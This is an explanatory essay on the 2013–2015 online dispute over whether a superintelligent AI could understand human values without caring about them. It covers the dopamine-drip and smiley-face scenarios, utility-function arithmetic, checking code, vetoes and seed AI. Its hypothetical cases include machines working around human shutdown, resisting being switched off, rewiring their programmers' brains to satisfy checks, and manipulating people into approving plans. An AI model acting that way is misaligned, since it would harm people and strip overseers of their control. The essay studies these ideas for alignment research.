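# The 2013–2015 dispute over AI that understands human values but does not care about them

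## What was the dispute about, and who took part?

Between 2012 and 2015, a handful of researchers and writers argued about whether an extremely intelligent machine could carry out a well-meant instruction in a way that would horrify the people who gave it. Most of the argument took place on websites, with one symposium paper partway through. Both sides kept returning to an example from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University. In November 2012 he wrote on the *New Yorker*'s website that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximizing human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Dopamine is a brain chemical that popular writing links with pleasure. In the example, the computer sets up the drips because it finds that a permanent supply of dopamine gives people more pleasure than any life they would choose for themselves.

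Nobody in the dispute defended the drip, but they disagreed about what would have gone wrong. One possibility is that the machine tries to work out what "human pleasure" means and gets the answer badly wrong. Richard Loosemore, who taught mathematics, physics and cognitive neuroscience at Wells College in New York State, thought that this made the story absurd, since a machine so confused could never have become powerful. Another possibility is that the machine understands its makers perfectly well but is indifferent to what they meant, because its goals don't refer to their intentions. Rob Bensinger, who later joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave that answer in the title of his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

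A comment on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of the argument took place, explains the indifference reading. Under the heading *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, the commenter agrees that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expects a superintelligence with the goal "make humans happy" to put everyone on the drip over their protests. But according to the commenter, Yudkowsky thinks the machine would listen to the protests and correct its beliefs, rather than being too sure of itself to do so. The problem would be its goals, which the protests would not change.

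### The terms of the argument

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, used the word for any extremely powerful AI that is smarter than humans, and added that worrying about such an AI did not commit him to expecting it soon. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses ordinary human accomplishments as the standard. An AI at the human level would compose ironic limericks, shop for Halloween costumes and debate the place of religion in politics as well as an average person does. A superhuman one would outdo the best human at all or almost all tasks, including writing novels and motivating employees. Skills like these require a close knowledge of people, so Loosemore and his opponents at least agreed that an AI with no idea why anyone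 would object to a dopamine drip would hardly be a superintelligence on this definition.

The pessimists, the writers at or near MIRI who expected a superintelligence to be disastrous by default, imagined that people would first write a seed AI, a much weaker program that would repeatedly rewrite itself into something better until it became a superintelligence. Programmers would choose its goals at the start of this process, but it would gain its deep knowledge of human beings near the end.

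Goals, in this literature, usually take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, described the standard picture fairly: the function yields a number for how far the AI prefers a given state of the world, and the AI acts so as to make the expected number as high as it can. In symbols, the machine picks the action *a* with the largest value of

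EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the machine takes the action, and U(*s*) is the number that the utility function assigns to that outcome. The probabilities come from the machine's world model, which is everything it believes or can predict, including its beliefs about what people want and mean.

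Some invented figures show how the two parts work together. Suppose that U measures only pleasure, on a scale up to 100. A plan to improve medicine, housing and the arts has an 80 percent chance of bringing average pleasure to 70 and a 20 percent chance of leaving it at 40, so its expected utility is 64. The drip has a 90 percent chance of reaching 95 and a 10 percent chance of going wrong and ending at 20, so its expected utility is 87.5, and the machine chooses it. Now suppose that a much better world model makes the machine certain that its makers would be appalled. U has no term for their horror, so this knowledge affects the calculation only if they might shut the machine down, which would lower the drip's chance of success and give the machine a reason to work around them. To change the decision itself, somebody has to change U. If U subtracts 100 points from any outcome that people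 were forced into, the drip's expected utility falls to −12.5, and the same machine with the same beliefs chooses the first plan.

In this dispute, understanding a value means being able to predict or state correctly what people would judge good or bad. Caring about a value means letting it guide one's choices for its own sake. A swindler who can tell exactly which lies a customer would resent understands honesty very well. A machine that respects people's consent only while they can still switch it off values consent as a means to something else, just as the swindler values a good reputation.

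Loosemore did not accept that a real mind would divide so neatly into beliefs and a fixed scoring rule. He thought the separation was specific to one family of designs, which nobody had ever got to work at a human level. The definitions above are therefore partly the pessimists' own terms, and part of the dispute was over whether those terms describe any machine that people could build.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

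The same argument had happened once before, with different people and a different example. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published a short article, "Super-Intelligent Machines", in which he proposed building AI whose basic motive would be human happiness. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more capable ones as their innate values, so that human happiness would act as a reward and human unhappiness as a punishment. The machine's goal would therefore come from examples, and nobody would have to write a definition of happiness.

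Yudkowsky replied in a chapter on AI and global risk, which began the exchange in 2006 and was published in revised form in 2008. The chapter gives an example of what he called technical failure, where code runs exactly as written but does not do what its author thinks it does. In the central passage, which Loosemore quotes, engineers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. If the network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person, and a superintelligence has that network hard-wired into it as its measure of success, then the easiest way to succeed may be to cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

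While the machine is weak, the easiest way for it to get smiles is to please people, so its behavior looks just as its makers hoped. It can get them another way only once it has nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI "appears to work fine during development" and becomes catastrophic after it has outgrown its programmers. Testing during development would not have exposed the fault, because the machine could not yet act on it.

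Hibbard objected in 2006 that Yudkowsky's story needs an AI intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Loosemore's later arguments developed from this objection. He called it "quite reasonable", and in the later version of his paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he added that he thought it was the majority opinion among lay people.

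Yudkowsky returned to the subject in "Magical Categories", a 2008 blog post, and again in a 2011 conference paper. He used "magical category" to mean a word like "happiness" that seems simple enough to convey with a few good examples, but whose boundary depends on many other things people value. In a passage that Loosemore reproduces, he argued that even a million labeled training pictures would not guarantee that the simplest boundary around the happy ones excludes every molecular smiley face an inventive AI could devise. If none of the pictures shows such a face, nothing in the training teaches the network to exclude it.

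He then added that disaster would follow even if the engineers somehow excluded all the tiny smiley faces and tiny smiling dolls. The machine would still have the goal of producing smiling human faces, and it would turn the available matter into as many of them as possible. In this version the network would classify everything correctly, and the disaster would come from the choice to maximize smiles.

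Yudkowsky thought that people who found all this incredible were imagining a sensible agent inside the computer, a ghost in the machine, that reads its own code as instructions, notices the programmer's mistake, and does the right thing instead. He wrote that Hibbard took it as obvious that a superintelligence would be too clever to misread its own code in this way. Yudkowsky replied that there is no agent separate from the code to read it. He agreed that it would be "an extremely good idea" to have an AI check its code against its makers' intentions, but the check would be more code, which could also go wrong. For example, an AI with the goal of maximizing its programmers' satisfaction with its code might satisfy them most fully by rewiring their brains.

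Hibbard's retort works against a machine that cannot tell a smiley face from a person, but Yudkowsky's scenario does not require such a machine. In his scenario, one component scores outcomes and another makes plans. The planner may fully understand the difference between a person and a drawing, and it would need to understand much of it to notice that drawings are easier to produce. Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the confusion, because he introduced the scenario as a question about how a network would classify a picture, and a new reader will naturally take it as a story about a machine making a silly mistake. The scenario also depends heavily on the word "hard-wired". It assumes that engineers would freeze the judgment of a crude early network and leave it in charge of a vastly more capable mind. That assumption was fair against Hibbard, who had proposed hard-wiring, but the scenario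 does not show whether it holds for AI in general.

### From the *New Yorker* to LessWrong

Marcus's article, "Moral Machines", brought the old quarrel to a much larger audience almost by accident. It was prompted by Google's driverless car and mentioned the dopamine drip only in passing. A LessWrong post about it, *“Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, noted that it dealt mainly with self-driving cars and robot soldiers. ("SI" is the Singularity Institute, MIRI's name until early 2013.) Marcus then compared the problem to the Sorcerer's Apprentice and to a genie who grants what people ask for "rather than what we truly desire", and he reassured readers that a small group of brave people was working on it. Loosemore observed drily that some of these people, at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, had either invented the frightening stories or were the keenest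 to spread them.

Loosemore had a point about where the stories came from. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, described a scenario similar to the drip in the institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, first published in 2011. In the passage that Loosemore quotes, a superintelligence with the goal of maximizing human happiness might find it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest "sitting quietly in jars" than to build a world that suits them as they are. Muehlhauser described this machine as "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity", so Loosemore could fairly ask what kind of benevolence would lead an intelligent machine to put people in jars.

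Loosemore's first reply to such stories, "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", appeared before the end of 2012 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank. Bensinger's essay, which quotes and responds to Loosemore's article, appeared on LessWrong on 6 September 2013 and received nearly 500 comments, including Loosemore's.

Loosemore presented his case to an academic audience at the symposia that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held at Stanford University on 24–26 March 2014. In his paper, he also criticized Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had argued in 2008 that almost any goal-driven AI would resist being switched off and would grab resources. He called the drip scenario the Maverick Nanny, the smiley-face scenario the Smiley Tiling Berserker, and Omohundro's machine the Gobbling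 Psychopath, and people still remember the scenarios by these nicknames.

In 2015 Loosemore posted a longer version on LessWrong, the site used by the people he was criticizing, and another long comment thread followed. He kept the same thesis but slightly softened one claim. In the symposium paper, an AI of the kind the pessimists feared would notice the contradiction in its design and modify itself "to make itself safe". In the LessWrong version, it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

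Both versions open with the admission that no existing AI came close to human ability. That was true, and it hampered both sides. They had no such machine to examine, so each reasoned from an idea of what an intelligent machine must be like. Loosemore based his on the human brain, and the pessimists based theirs on the theory of rational choice.

The exchange was also bad-tempered, though Bensinger kept to the arguments. Loosemore and Yudkowsky had been at odds since their time on SL4, an earlier mailing list that banned Loosemore. In this dispute, Yudkowsky called Loosemore a "permanent idiot" and Loosemore accused him of slander. LessWrong's readers voted many of Loosemore's comments down until the site hid them.

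Amid the insults, Loosemore repeatedly made a complaint that deserved an answer, which was that Bensinger was refuting something Loosemore had never claimed. He insisted that his article accepted the pessimists' own scenario, in which a machine sincerely tries to make people happy and, in doing so, concludes that the drip is the way to do it. His critics replied that the difficulty lay in giving a machine that goal in the first place, and that a machine that would install the drips had been pursuing some other goal from the beginning.

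## Why did Loosemore call these scenarios incoherent?

In "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", Loosemore took the machine's goal as given and attacked its choice of method. The machine is clever enough to outwit the whole human race, yet it believes that a plan will make people happy when every one of them is telling it that the plan won't. His argument has three premises:

1. A machine that could overpower humanity would have to reason well about subtle matters, including what people will do when they try to switch it off.
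2. A machine that settles on the dopamine drip as the way to make people happy, while they all protest, is reasoning very badly about a subtle matter.
3. A machine that reasons so badly about happiness would reason just as badly about other things.

It follows that a machine confused enough to choose the drip would be too weak to force it on anyone.

In a later restatement, Loosemore argued that such a machine would have to overlook the facts that happiness comes in degrees, that people are unsure about it and change their minds, that some don't want too much of it, and that much of the world's literature deals with these complications. He thought a machine that missed all this would also be fooled by the people who came to switch it off, and that opponents who believed otherwise had to prove it.

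The pessimists agreed that a dangerous machine must reason well about people, but they denied that choosing the drip shows bad reasoning. If the machine's goal uses "happy" in its everyday sense, choosing the drip is a gross mistake, and Loosemore could fairly call the machine stupid. But if the goal is only to maximize a measurement of pleasure, the machine has made no mistake, because the drip scores highest.

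The short argument also doesn't adequately support the step from one blunder to general incompetence. Systems are often good at one task and bad at others. A chess program, for example, can beat every grandmaster and be useless at everything else. Loosemore offered a better reason in 2015. The machine in the story hears the protests, so it has the information, but it disregards them. He asked why anyone would suppose that it had ignored an inconvenient truth only this once. He thought it more likely that the machine had done so throughout its "childhood", in which case it could hardly have become superintelligent.

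A commenter under Loosemore's essay replied that a wrong top-level goal, unlike most other errors, doesn't stop a machine from taking over the world. This is a good answer. A young machine with the goal of maximizing measured pleasure has as much use for physics, money and a knowledge of people as a machine with a better goal. It would correct its mistakes about all of these because they would lower its score on measured pleasure. No string of early blunders would therefore hold it back.

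### Two designs for a mind

By 2014 Loosemore had argued that intelligent people believed such stories because they were all picturing one kind of machine, which he named the Canonical Logical AI. Its designers begin with "atoms" of knowledge, symbols that each stand for something in the world, such as *person* or *happy*. Logical rules join the atoms into statements, each with a degree of truth, and further rules derive new statements from old ones.

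He added the restriction that an atom has no working parts that could make a combination of atoms behave unpredictably. He also required each atom to have a clear meaning, so no concept exists only as a pattern spread across many atoms. Engineers might attach a neural network to such a machine to process camera images, but the machine's core would consist of explicit statements.

A separate module for motivation and goals governs what the machine does. It stores each goal as a statement, in the same form as the machine's knowledge, and breaks it down into subgoals. From "maximize human happiness" it might derive "raise dopamine levels", and from that "manufacture pumps and needles". It then picks the plan with the highest expected utility. Loosemore saw this as an extension of the problem-solving programs that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote at the beginning of AI research, which looked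 for steps to reduce the difference between the present state and the goal.

His alternative was a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. Its elements have working parts, but may mean nothing individually. Many weak constraints connect them, each a mild pressure for or against certain elements being active together. In the process called "relaxation", all the elements adjust at once until they satisfy as many constraints as they can.

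In the 2015 thread, Loosemore gave the example of the Interactive Activation model, an early simulation of how people recognize words. If a four-letter word begins with WOR and a smudge makes the last letter look equally like a K and an R, the element for K strengthens the element for WORK, which strengthens K in return. R isn't strengthened this way because WORR isn't a word. The network settles on K, though nobody gave it a rule about smudges. Loosemore admired the model because it dropped step-by-step procedures, kept only the weak constraints, and worked better.

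Motivation in a swarm system would work in the same way. Concern for people's happiness would be one of thousands of pressures, including others about consent, harm, deception and moderation, and the drip would conflict with nearly all of them. Because no single statement would define the goal, one mistake could not misdirect the whole system.

Loosemore then counted the systems of each type that worked at or near the human level. He found no logical AIs and about seven billion swarm intelligences, meaning the world's population. This is a fair point against anyone who calls the behavior of logical AIs inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that his own design would be safe. He acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had built a complete swarm relaxation AI. Humans were therefore his only examples, and some have done appalling things to others while knowing full well what their victims wanted.

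### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore thought that the pessimists' machines had a particular flaw, which he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Once such a machine reaches a conclusion, it cannot consider the possibility that its own reasoning has led it astray, whatever evidence it meets afterwards. The machine may still be uncertain about things, and its conclusions may come with probabilities attached, but nothing in the wider context can reopen them. With this idea he built a longer argument:

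1. The frightening scenarios all involve a Canonical Logical AI.
2. The machine in these scenarios obeys the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
3. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong.
4. When its makers protest against the drip, it has overwhelming evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
5. A machine that knows it is fallible, and must act as if it were infallible, has a contradiction at its core.
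6. No machine with such a contradiction could become superintelligent and stay that way.

If all six are true, the machine in the scenarios is impossible.

Loosemore had good reason to say that a superintelligence would know it was fallible. It would realize that abstract symbols often lack a clear meaning. For example, it might use the symbol *infelicity* without being sure that it could identify an infelicity. New information can overturn what it knows, and its probabilities contain errors. Its engineers may keep revising its reasoning engine, with unexpected effects on its conclusions. Because its time and memory are limited, it must cut its searches short, and the answer may depend on where it stops.

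Loosemore had much more trouble showing that anyone believed in the doctrine. His main evidence was a 2012 chapter in which Muehlhauser and Louie Helm imagined a "Golem Genie", an immensely powerful servant that follows instructions precisely. They gave it a property called Literalness, meaning that it recognizes "only precise specifications of rules and values" and therefore violates common sense. Loosemore took this as a clear statement of the doctrine. But Literalness concerns what the genie treats as its instructions, and a genie could follow a rule to the letter while doubting all its beliefs about the world.

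Loosemore's other evidence was a conversation with Omohundro at the 2014 symposium. According to Loosemore's reply in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Omohundro accepted "without hesitation" that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing. Only Loosemore's account is on record, and Omohundro may have been agreeing only that such machines have fixed goals.

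A small change between the two versions of the paper shows the difficulty. Both contain an imaginary conversation in which the programmers tell the Maverick Nanny that its plan results from a design error. In 2014, Loosemore had the machine answer "I don't care", as the pessimists expected. In 2015, he had it add that it didn't care because its conclusions were correct, a reason the pessimists had never given.

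### Doubting a conclusion and doubting a goal

The commenter Furcas, who defended the indifference reading (see the previous section), called the doctrine "completely crazy" and denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed it. In Furcas's account, the machine does its best to make people happy "in its acknowledged fallibility". It can doubt any of its conclusions without doubting its goal.

Another commenter suggested that "goal infallibility" would be a better name for what Loosemore had in mind. Suppose the Nanny's goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a pattern taken from its training data. It might welcome advice about chemistry and revise its plans. But, as the commenter explained in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, arguments about true happiness or human rights would be irrelevant to it, because they have no bearing on brain chemistry.

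Loosemore answered that this missed his point. He had invented the doctrine as a label for behavior the pessimists openly predicted, in which the machine knows of massive evidence that its plan conflicts with the goal meant to justify it and carries out the plan anyway. Since the label only described this behavior, he couldn't see how anyone could deny that it applied.

A third commenter then noticed that Loosemore had described the machine in two different ways. In his essay, it does something stupid because it regards its conclusions as beyond question. In his comments, it realizes the action is stupid, but its programming compels it to go ahead. Loosemore said he had meant something close to the second, and that nobody should agonize over the difference because the pessimists hadn't been clear about it themselves.

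Only the essay's description contains a contradiction. A machine that believed its conclusions were always right, and also knew that they were sometimes wrong, would hold two incompatible beliefs. But a machine can know what its makers meant and do something else without holding incompatible beliefs. Similarly, a judge may be certain that lawmakers intended one thing and still apply the law's wording, which requires another. People may think her heartless or pedantic, but her beliefs are consistent.

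Loosemore tried to close this gap with the example of a superintelligent gardening machine whose goal is to pick some strawberries. Its planning system concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The machine knows that it will deliver smears of charcoal to the kitchen, and it hears the people there protest. Loosemore argued that if the machine goes ahead anyway, it is acting as though it believed its planning system was always right, and that this amounts to an implicit belief.

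Loosemore was right about the gardener, because its plan would not deliver the strawberries it was supposed to deliver. Any competent machine would drop the flamethrower, even if it didn't care about the people in the kitchen. The drip resembles this case only if the Nanny's goal is happiness in the everyday sense. If its goal is a high reading on a measure of pleasure, the drip achieves that goal, and the protests are not evidence of a planning error.

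The calculation from the previous section shows what Loosemore's machine would need. There, the drip scored 87.5 if only pleasure counted and −12.5 if forcing people cost 100 points, against 64 for the better plan. Now suppose that the machine isn't sure which of these utility functions is the right one, and weights each by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*U*) × Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*),

where the first sum runs over the candidate utility functions. If the machine gives the version with the penalty a 10 percent chance of being right, the drip scores 77.5 and wins. If the protests persuade it to raise that chance to 90 percent, the drip falls to −2.5 and loses. This machine behaves just as Loosemore thought any superintelligence must, since the protests change its mind about what it ought to be doing.

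However, a machine will treat protests as evidence about its goal only if someone builds it to do so. The standard design does not, and it assigns no probabilities to rival goals. A commenter on Loosemore's essay called adding these features "highly nontrivial" and described a regress. If a machine revises a goal for a reason, that reason must come from a higher goal, which raises the same question. At some point the designers have to fix a standard, and they may get it wrong.

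### Checking code and "Do What I Mean"

Loosemore believed that engineers could solve most of this by adding "checking code", which would compare what the machine planned to do with what its programmers said they intended, and step in if the two didn't match. Yudkowsky had welcomed this kind of check in principle, but warned that the machine might rewire its programmers' brains to satisfy it. He had the same doubts about "Do What I Mean", an old programmers' phrase for software that works out what its user intended.

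Loosemore retold the warning as a comedy. The machine decides to put a smiley shape into every molecule in the universe, but its checking code makes it ask the programmers first. They say no, so it abducts them and rewires their brains to make them say yes. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before it acts would rewire the programmers without first asking whether they minded.

Loosemore concluded that Yudkowsky was secretly letting efficiency override everything else, and in 2015 he called this a "bait-and-switch". He wrote that it would be trivial to put efficiency well down the list of priorities, and that the whole argument would then fail.

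Yudkowsky and Loosemore were describing different kinds of check. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers' satisfaction is a quantity for the machine to maximize. Rewiring their brains raises that quantity, so the machine isn't overriding its check, and moving efficiency down the list would make no difference. Loosemore had in mind a veto that blocks any action, including rewiring someone's brain, until people have approved it. His question was a good one, but it was an objection to a design that Yudkowsky hadn't been discussing.

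A veto is the more promising idea, and Loosemore described one in the thread. The machine would first check whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them. If the plan is forceful, the machine would consult a sample of people. At the first hint of an objection it would consult everyone, even if there were 100 billion of them, and it would not go ahead if anyone objected. People could refuse a plan just because they couldn't understand it.

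A commenter found two weak points in Loosemore's procedure. First, the machine needs a concept of "forcing" that matches ours in unfamiliar cases as well as ordinary ones, and its designers would have to locate that concept among all its others. Second, a machine that searches for plans people will approve of may find plans that manipulate them into approving. Elsewhere in the thread, a critic of Loosemore's constraints worried that a machine that must satisfy every one of them may never do anything useful. Giving every person on Earth a veto could cause the same problem, since few large plans would please everyone.

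### Can many weak constraints keep a machine safe?

Loosemore's answer to the worry about concepts depended on his swarm design. He argued that such a machine would automatically count manipulation as force. Many constraints would link manipulation to deception, deception to harm, and so on to unfriendliness, so nobody would need to list manipulation as a special case. He also argued that two intelligent systems that built their concepts this way would tend to arrive at the same ones. He expected engineers to raise the machine from a "baby state" and watch its motives for deviations as it grew.

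The commenter saw that this rests on errors being independent. If they are, a concept that depends on a great many constraints is very unlikely to go wrong, because many of the constraints would have to be wrong together. The commenter had little confidence that the errors would be independent. Loosemore replied that the constraints in such systems were extremely independent, but gave no evidence for it.

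The reliability of many constraints together depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 101 constraints vote on whether a plan is acceptable, and that each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is less than one in ten billion. But suppose that they all developed from the same examples, and that in 2 percent of cases those examples make them all wrong in the same way. The machine will then be wrong at least 2 percent of the time, even with a million more such constraints. A powerful machine that searches through enormous numbers of plans would be especially likely to come across those cases.

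Loosemore admitted that there is no mathematical guarantee that swarm systems will behave well, but he thought they might be far more reliable than any system that does have such a guarantee. He hoped eventually to prove something about them with the methods physicists use for gas molecules, but he hadn't done so by the time of the thread.

Loosemore then challenged his opponents to name any failure that could still happen in a machine with a massive array of constraints. One of them named several in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* In one example, the machine weighs the constraints wrongly and sterilizes everyone to satisfy people who want humanity to die out. The critic also cited the market economy, an existing swarm system in which billions of people each apply small pressures. Markets solve some problems better than any planner, but hardly anyone would trust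 them to be friendly.

### Would the machine repair itself?

Loosemore's case ends with surprising optimism. Loosemore predicted that if anyone did build a logical AI, it would notice the "logical train wreck" in its own design and turn itself into a swarm intelligence, with the checking code made as secure as possible. In the 2015 version, the engineers recruit the machine to help with its own redesign long before it could carry out the dopamine-drip scenario. It recommends the change because it predicts that it will otherwise become less stable, not because of human values.

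This prediction is hard to reconcile with Loosemore's claim that the contradiction would paralyze the machine before it became intelligent enough to be a threat. A paralyzed machine could not do the engineering that the prediction requires, yet he presented both outcomes as consequences of the same flaw.

Even a machine that redesigned itself would need a standard for judging the new design. A commenter pointed out that when Loosemore wrote of the "best way" for the machine to change, "best" had to refer to a goal, and the only goal available was the original one. The machine would have an excellent reason to think more flexibly, because that would help it produce more pleasure, but no such reason to give its makers a veto over the drip. The likely result is a swarm intelligence that pursues the old goal with better judgment about everything else.

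When pressed in the thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Loosemore retreated to a weaker claim. He wrote that with certain types of planning mechanism "you absolutely would get the crazy (to us) behaviors" that the pessimists described. He wasn't worried, because he thought such machines would behave erratically throughout their development and never learn enough to outsmart humanity. He had therefore given up the claim that the Maverick Nanny is a contradiction in terms, and was instead predicting that engineers would never get such a machine to work well enough to be dangerous.

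Some readers accused Loosemore of settling the question by definition, by declaring that no *true* superintelligence would install the drip. He replied with an analogy. If someone claims that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, we can doubt it without redefining "sea slug", because sea slugs are too small and their mouths too soft. This defense is sound in principle, but it requires equally plain facts about AI. In 2015 his main fact was that decades of work on logical AI had produced nothing close to a human mind, which left open whether some other kind of machine could combine great ability with a bad goal.

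### The parts of the argument that survive

Loosemore's objection to the sealed-off goal module was stronger. The pessimists often wrote as though an agent must, by definition, have a fixed goal. When a commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* defended this view as no more controversial than "programs execute their code", another replied that unstable programs execute their code too. A machine built to make paperclips may crash while executing its code, but that doesn't mean crashing was its goal. Whether a goal stays fixed while the rest of the system changes therefore depends on the design. Some machines may protect their goals from revision, and others may let them shift as they learn, as people's goals do.

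This doesn't make a shifting goal safe, since it could shift in any direction. But it does mean that the pessimists needed an argument about which designs people would actually build, and they couldn't get one from a calculation with a utility function. Whether intelligence and goals are independent in principle is a separate question, and Loosemore insisted that his case didn't depend on machines sharing human morals.

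Later developments have also supported his technical views. In 2015 he complained that rigid loyalty to logical designs had held AI back for nearly sixty years, and he praised the neural network researcher Yann LeCun for lecturing on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, much closer to his swarm than to his logical machine, at least in how they represent concepts.

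Loosemore's judgment of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, has held up less well. He called it "just a disaster" as a main principle for a mind, because so much other machinery would have to pick out the relevant situations and responses that the reward signal would hardly matter. When a commenter cited DeepMind's Atari-playing program, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, as perhaps the most general AI yet developed, Loosemore treated this as a joke. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to shape how their largest networks behave.

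## How does "the genie knows, but doesn't care" answer him?

Bensinger published his essay six months before Loosemore's symposium paper, so it answers only the short 2012 argument that a machine confused enough to choose the dopamine drip would be too weak to force it on anyone. The essay begins with a parody in which the narrator summons a superintelligence, tells it, "I wish for my values to be fulfilled!" and soon finds himself sitting in a heap of ashes, wondering what went wrong. He reasons that a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to grant the wish, and that it can't have hated him, because nobody built it to hate. He concludes that the disaster is impossible and the world is safe.

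Bensinger pointed out that, by the same reasoning, nobody would need to work on Friendly AI, the older name for a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. Programmers would only have to tell the machine "Be Friendly". If it couldn't understand the instruction, it would be too dumb to do any harm, and if it could, getting it to obey would be easy.

The narrator has overlooked the possibility that the machine is clever, strong and free of malice, but doesn't care what he meant. Bensinger thought fiction makes this easy to miss, because the genies who ruin wishes in stories are either tricksters or bunglers, and both are recognizably human. If a real wish-granting machine responded to a spoken wish at all, it would do so in whatever way best suited the goals it already had.

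### Three routes to a friendly machine

Bensinger took Loosemore's argument to imply a plan for safe AI in which engineers would build a machine that understands what people mean in general, tell it to satisfy human preferences, and wait for it to become clever enough to work out what those are. He compared this plan with two others. In one, engineers would find out what a preference is in general and build a machine that discovers human preferences and satisfies them. In the other, they would work out human preferences themselves and write them into the program.

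He listed seven problems with the plan that relies on language. Four of them are about how hard meaning might be:

- There may be no single thing called meaning. If brains store different kinds of content in very different ways, engineers might face ten thousand separate problems.
- A machine might need a detailed account of human beliefs and values before it could interpret what people say. The plan would then include the very work that it was supposed to avoid.
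- Language could be messier than ethics, since it evolved recently and may vary more between people and depend more on culture.
- No simple list of conditions captures what a sentence means, and people's concepts are neither stable nor clearly separated from one another.

These worries were reasonable in 2013 but have little force now, because developers have since built machines that handle ordinary language very well without needing a theory of meaning first.

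Another of the seven problems, which has held up better, is that a machine that understands every command still needs something to make it carry them out. Bensinger wrote that the word "do" in "do what you're told" leaves "a lot of dangerous wiggle room". One commenter imagined an AI whose main goal is to understand what he means and whose secondary goal is his happiness. The AI rebuilds him into somebody easier to understand. It does this without misreading its main goal, because a simpler person makes that goal easier to achieve.

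The last two problems are about the order of events. A seed AI can't obey the instruction "start understanding what I mean" until it understands that instruction. Its programmers also can't ask a superintelligence what code to put in the seed, because no superintelligence will exist until they have written the seed.

Phil Goetz, a commenter with long experience of building AI systems, thought that an instruction in English might nevertheless be the safest choice. He expected a formal definition of human values to fail catastrophically if it contained even one mistake, just as some logic programs can prove any falsehood once they contain a single false statement. An English instruction could also fail, but he expected the worst result to resemble "With Folded Hands", Jack Williamson's story about robots that protect people so zealously that people have nothing left to do.

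Bensinger replied that the machine would reason in mathematics even if its makers gave it an English sentence. It would construct a formal version of the sentence for itself, and he couldn't see why this would be safer than having it learn people's preferences directly. He was right that the English sentence doesn't remove the need for a goal inside the machine. But Goetz had a point about brittleness, since a concept that a machine learns from a vast number of uses may survive small errors that would ruin a definition.

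### The seed comes before the superintelligence

Bensinger thought the order of events caused the most confusion. He quoted a typical objection that an AI isn't superintelligent if it doesn't know that its makers want paperclips "without killing anyone", and that if it does know, they can simply program it to make paperclips in the way they mean.

The objection runs together two machines that exist at different times. The superintelligence knows what its makers mean, but they are programming the seed, which doesn't. Bensinger's account of what happens has three stages:

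1. Programmers write the seed's utility function at a time when neither they nor the seed can say exactly what people value.
2. The seed repeatedly improves itself. It judges each change by the utility function it already has, so it becomes better at pursuing the same goals.
3. It becomes a superintelligence and understands people's values better than they do. This knowledge enters its world model, but its goals are still the ones from the first stage.

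Bensinger argued that programmers could not solve the problem by telling the seed to replace its goals later, once it is clever enough to understand what friendliness is. That instruction would also have to be code, and the machine has no built-in understanding of what its programmers mean by "friendliness". They would have to give it criteria for recognizing friendliness, and it would then remake itself to fit those criteria. He wrote that if one of them was slightly wrong, "we lose the world".

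"The genie knows, but doesn't care" grants that an unfriendly superintelligence could work out what friendliness requires and rewrite itself to be friendly if it wanted to. It could even simulate its programmers and learn that they would bitterly regret the code they had written. But it would have no reason to act on this knowledge, and would carry on converting the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes our own, into paperclips. Programmers who found the code that makes a machine care about their true intentions would have solved the problem of Friendly AI, so they can't use that code as a way around the problem.

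Loosemore objected in the comments that a superintelligence would know that its makers wrote its goal code to make people happy, and that such code often fails, so it couldn't sensibly go ahead with the drip. A commenter replied that the outcome depends on where the machine stores the original aim. If "make people happy" is still its current goal and the code is only a means to it, the machine will correct the code, and the commenter said nobody at MIRI would disagree. If the aim exists only in the faulty code, the machine has a different goal from the one its makers intended.

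Bensinger made the same point with code comments, the notes programmers leave for human readers. A programmer can write beside a block of code that it is supposed to maximize human pleasure, but the comment doesn't change what the code does. This is a good reply to Loosemore, because his machine behaves well only if somebody has already given it the aim in a usable form.

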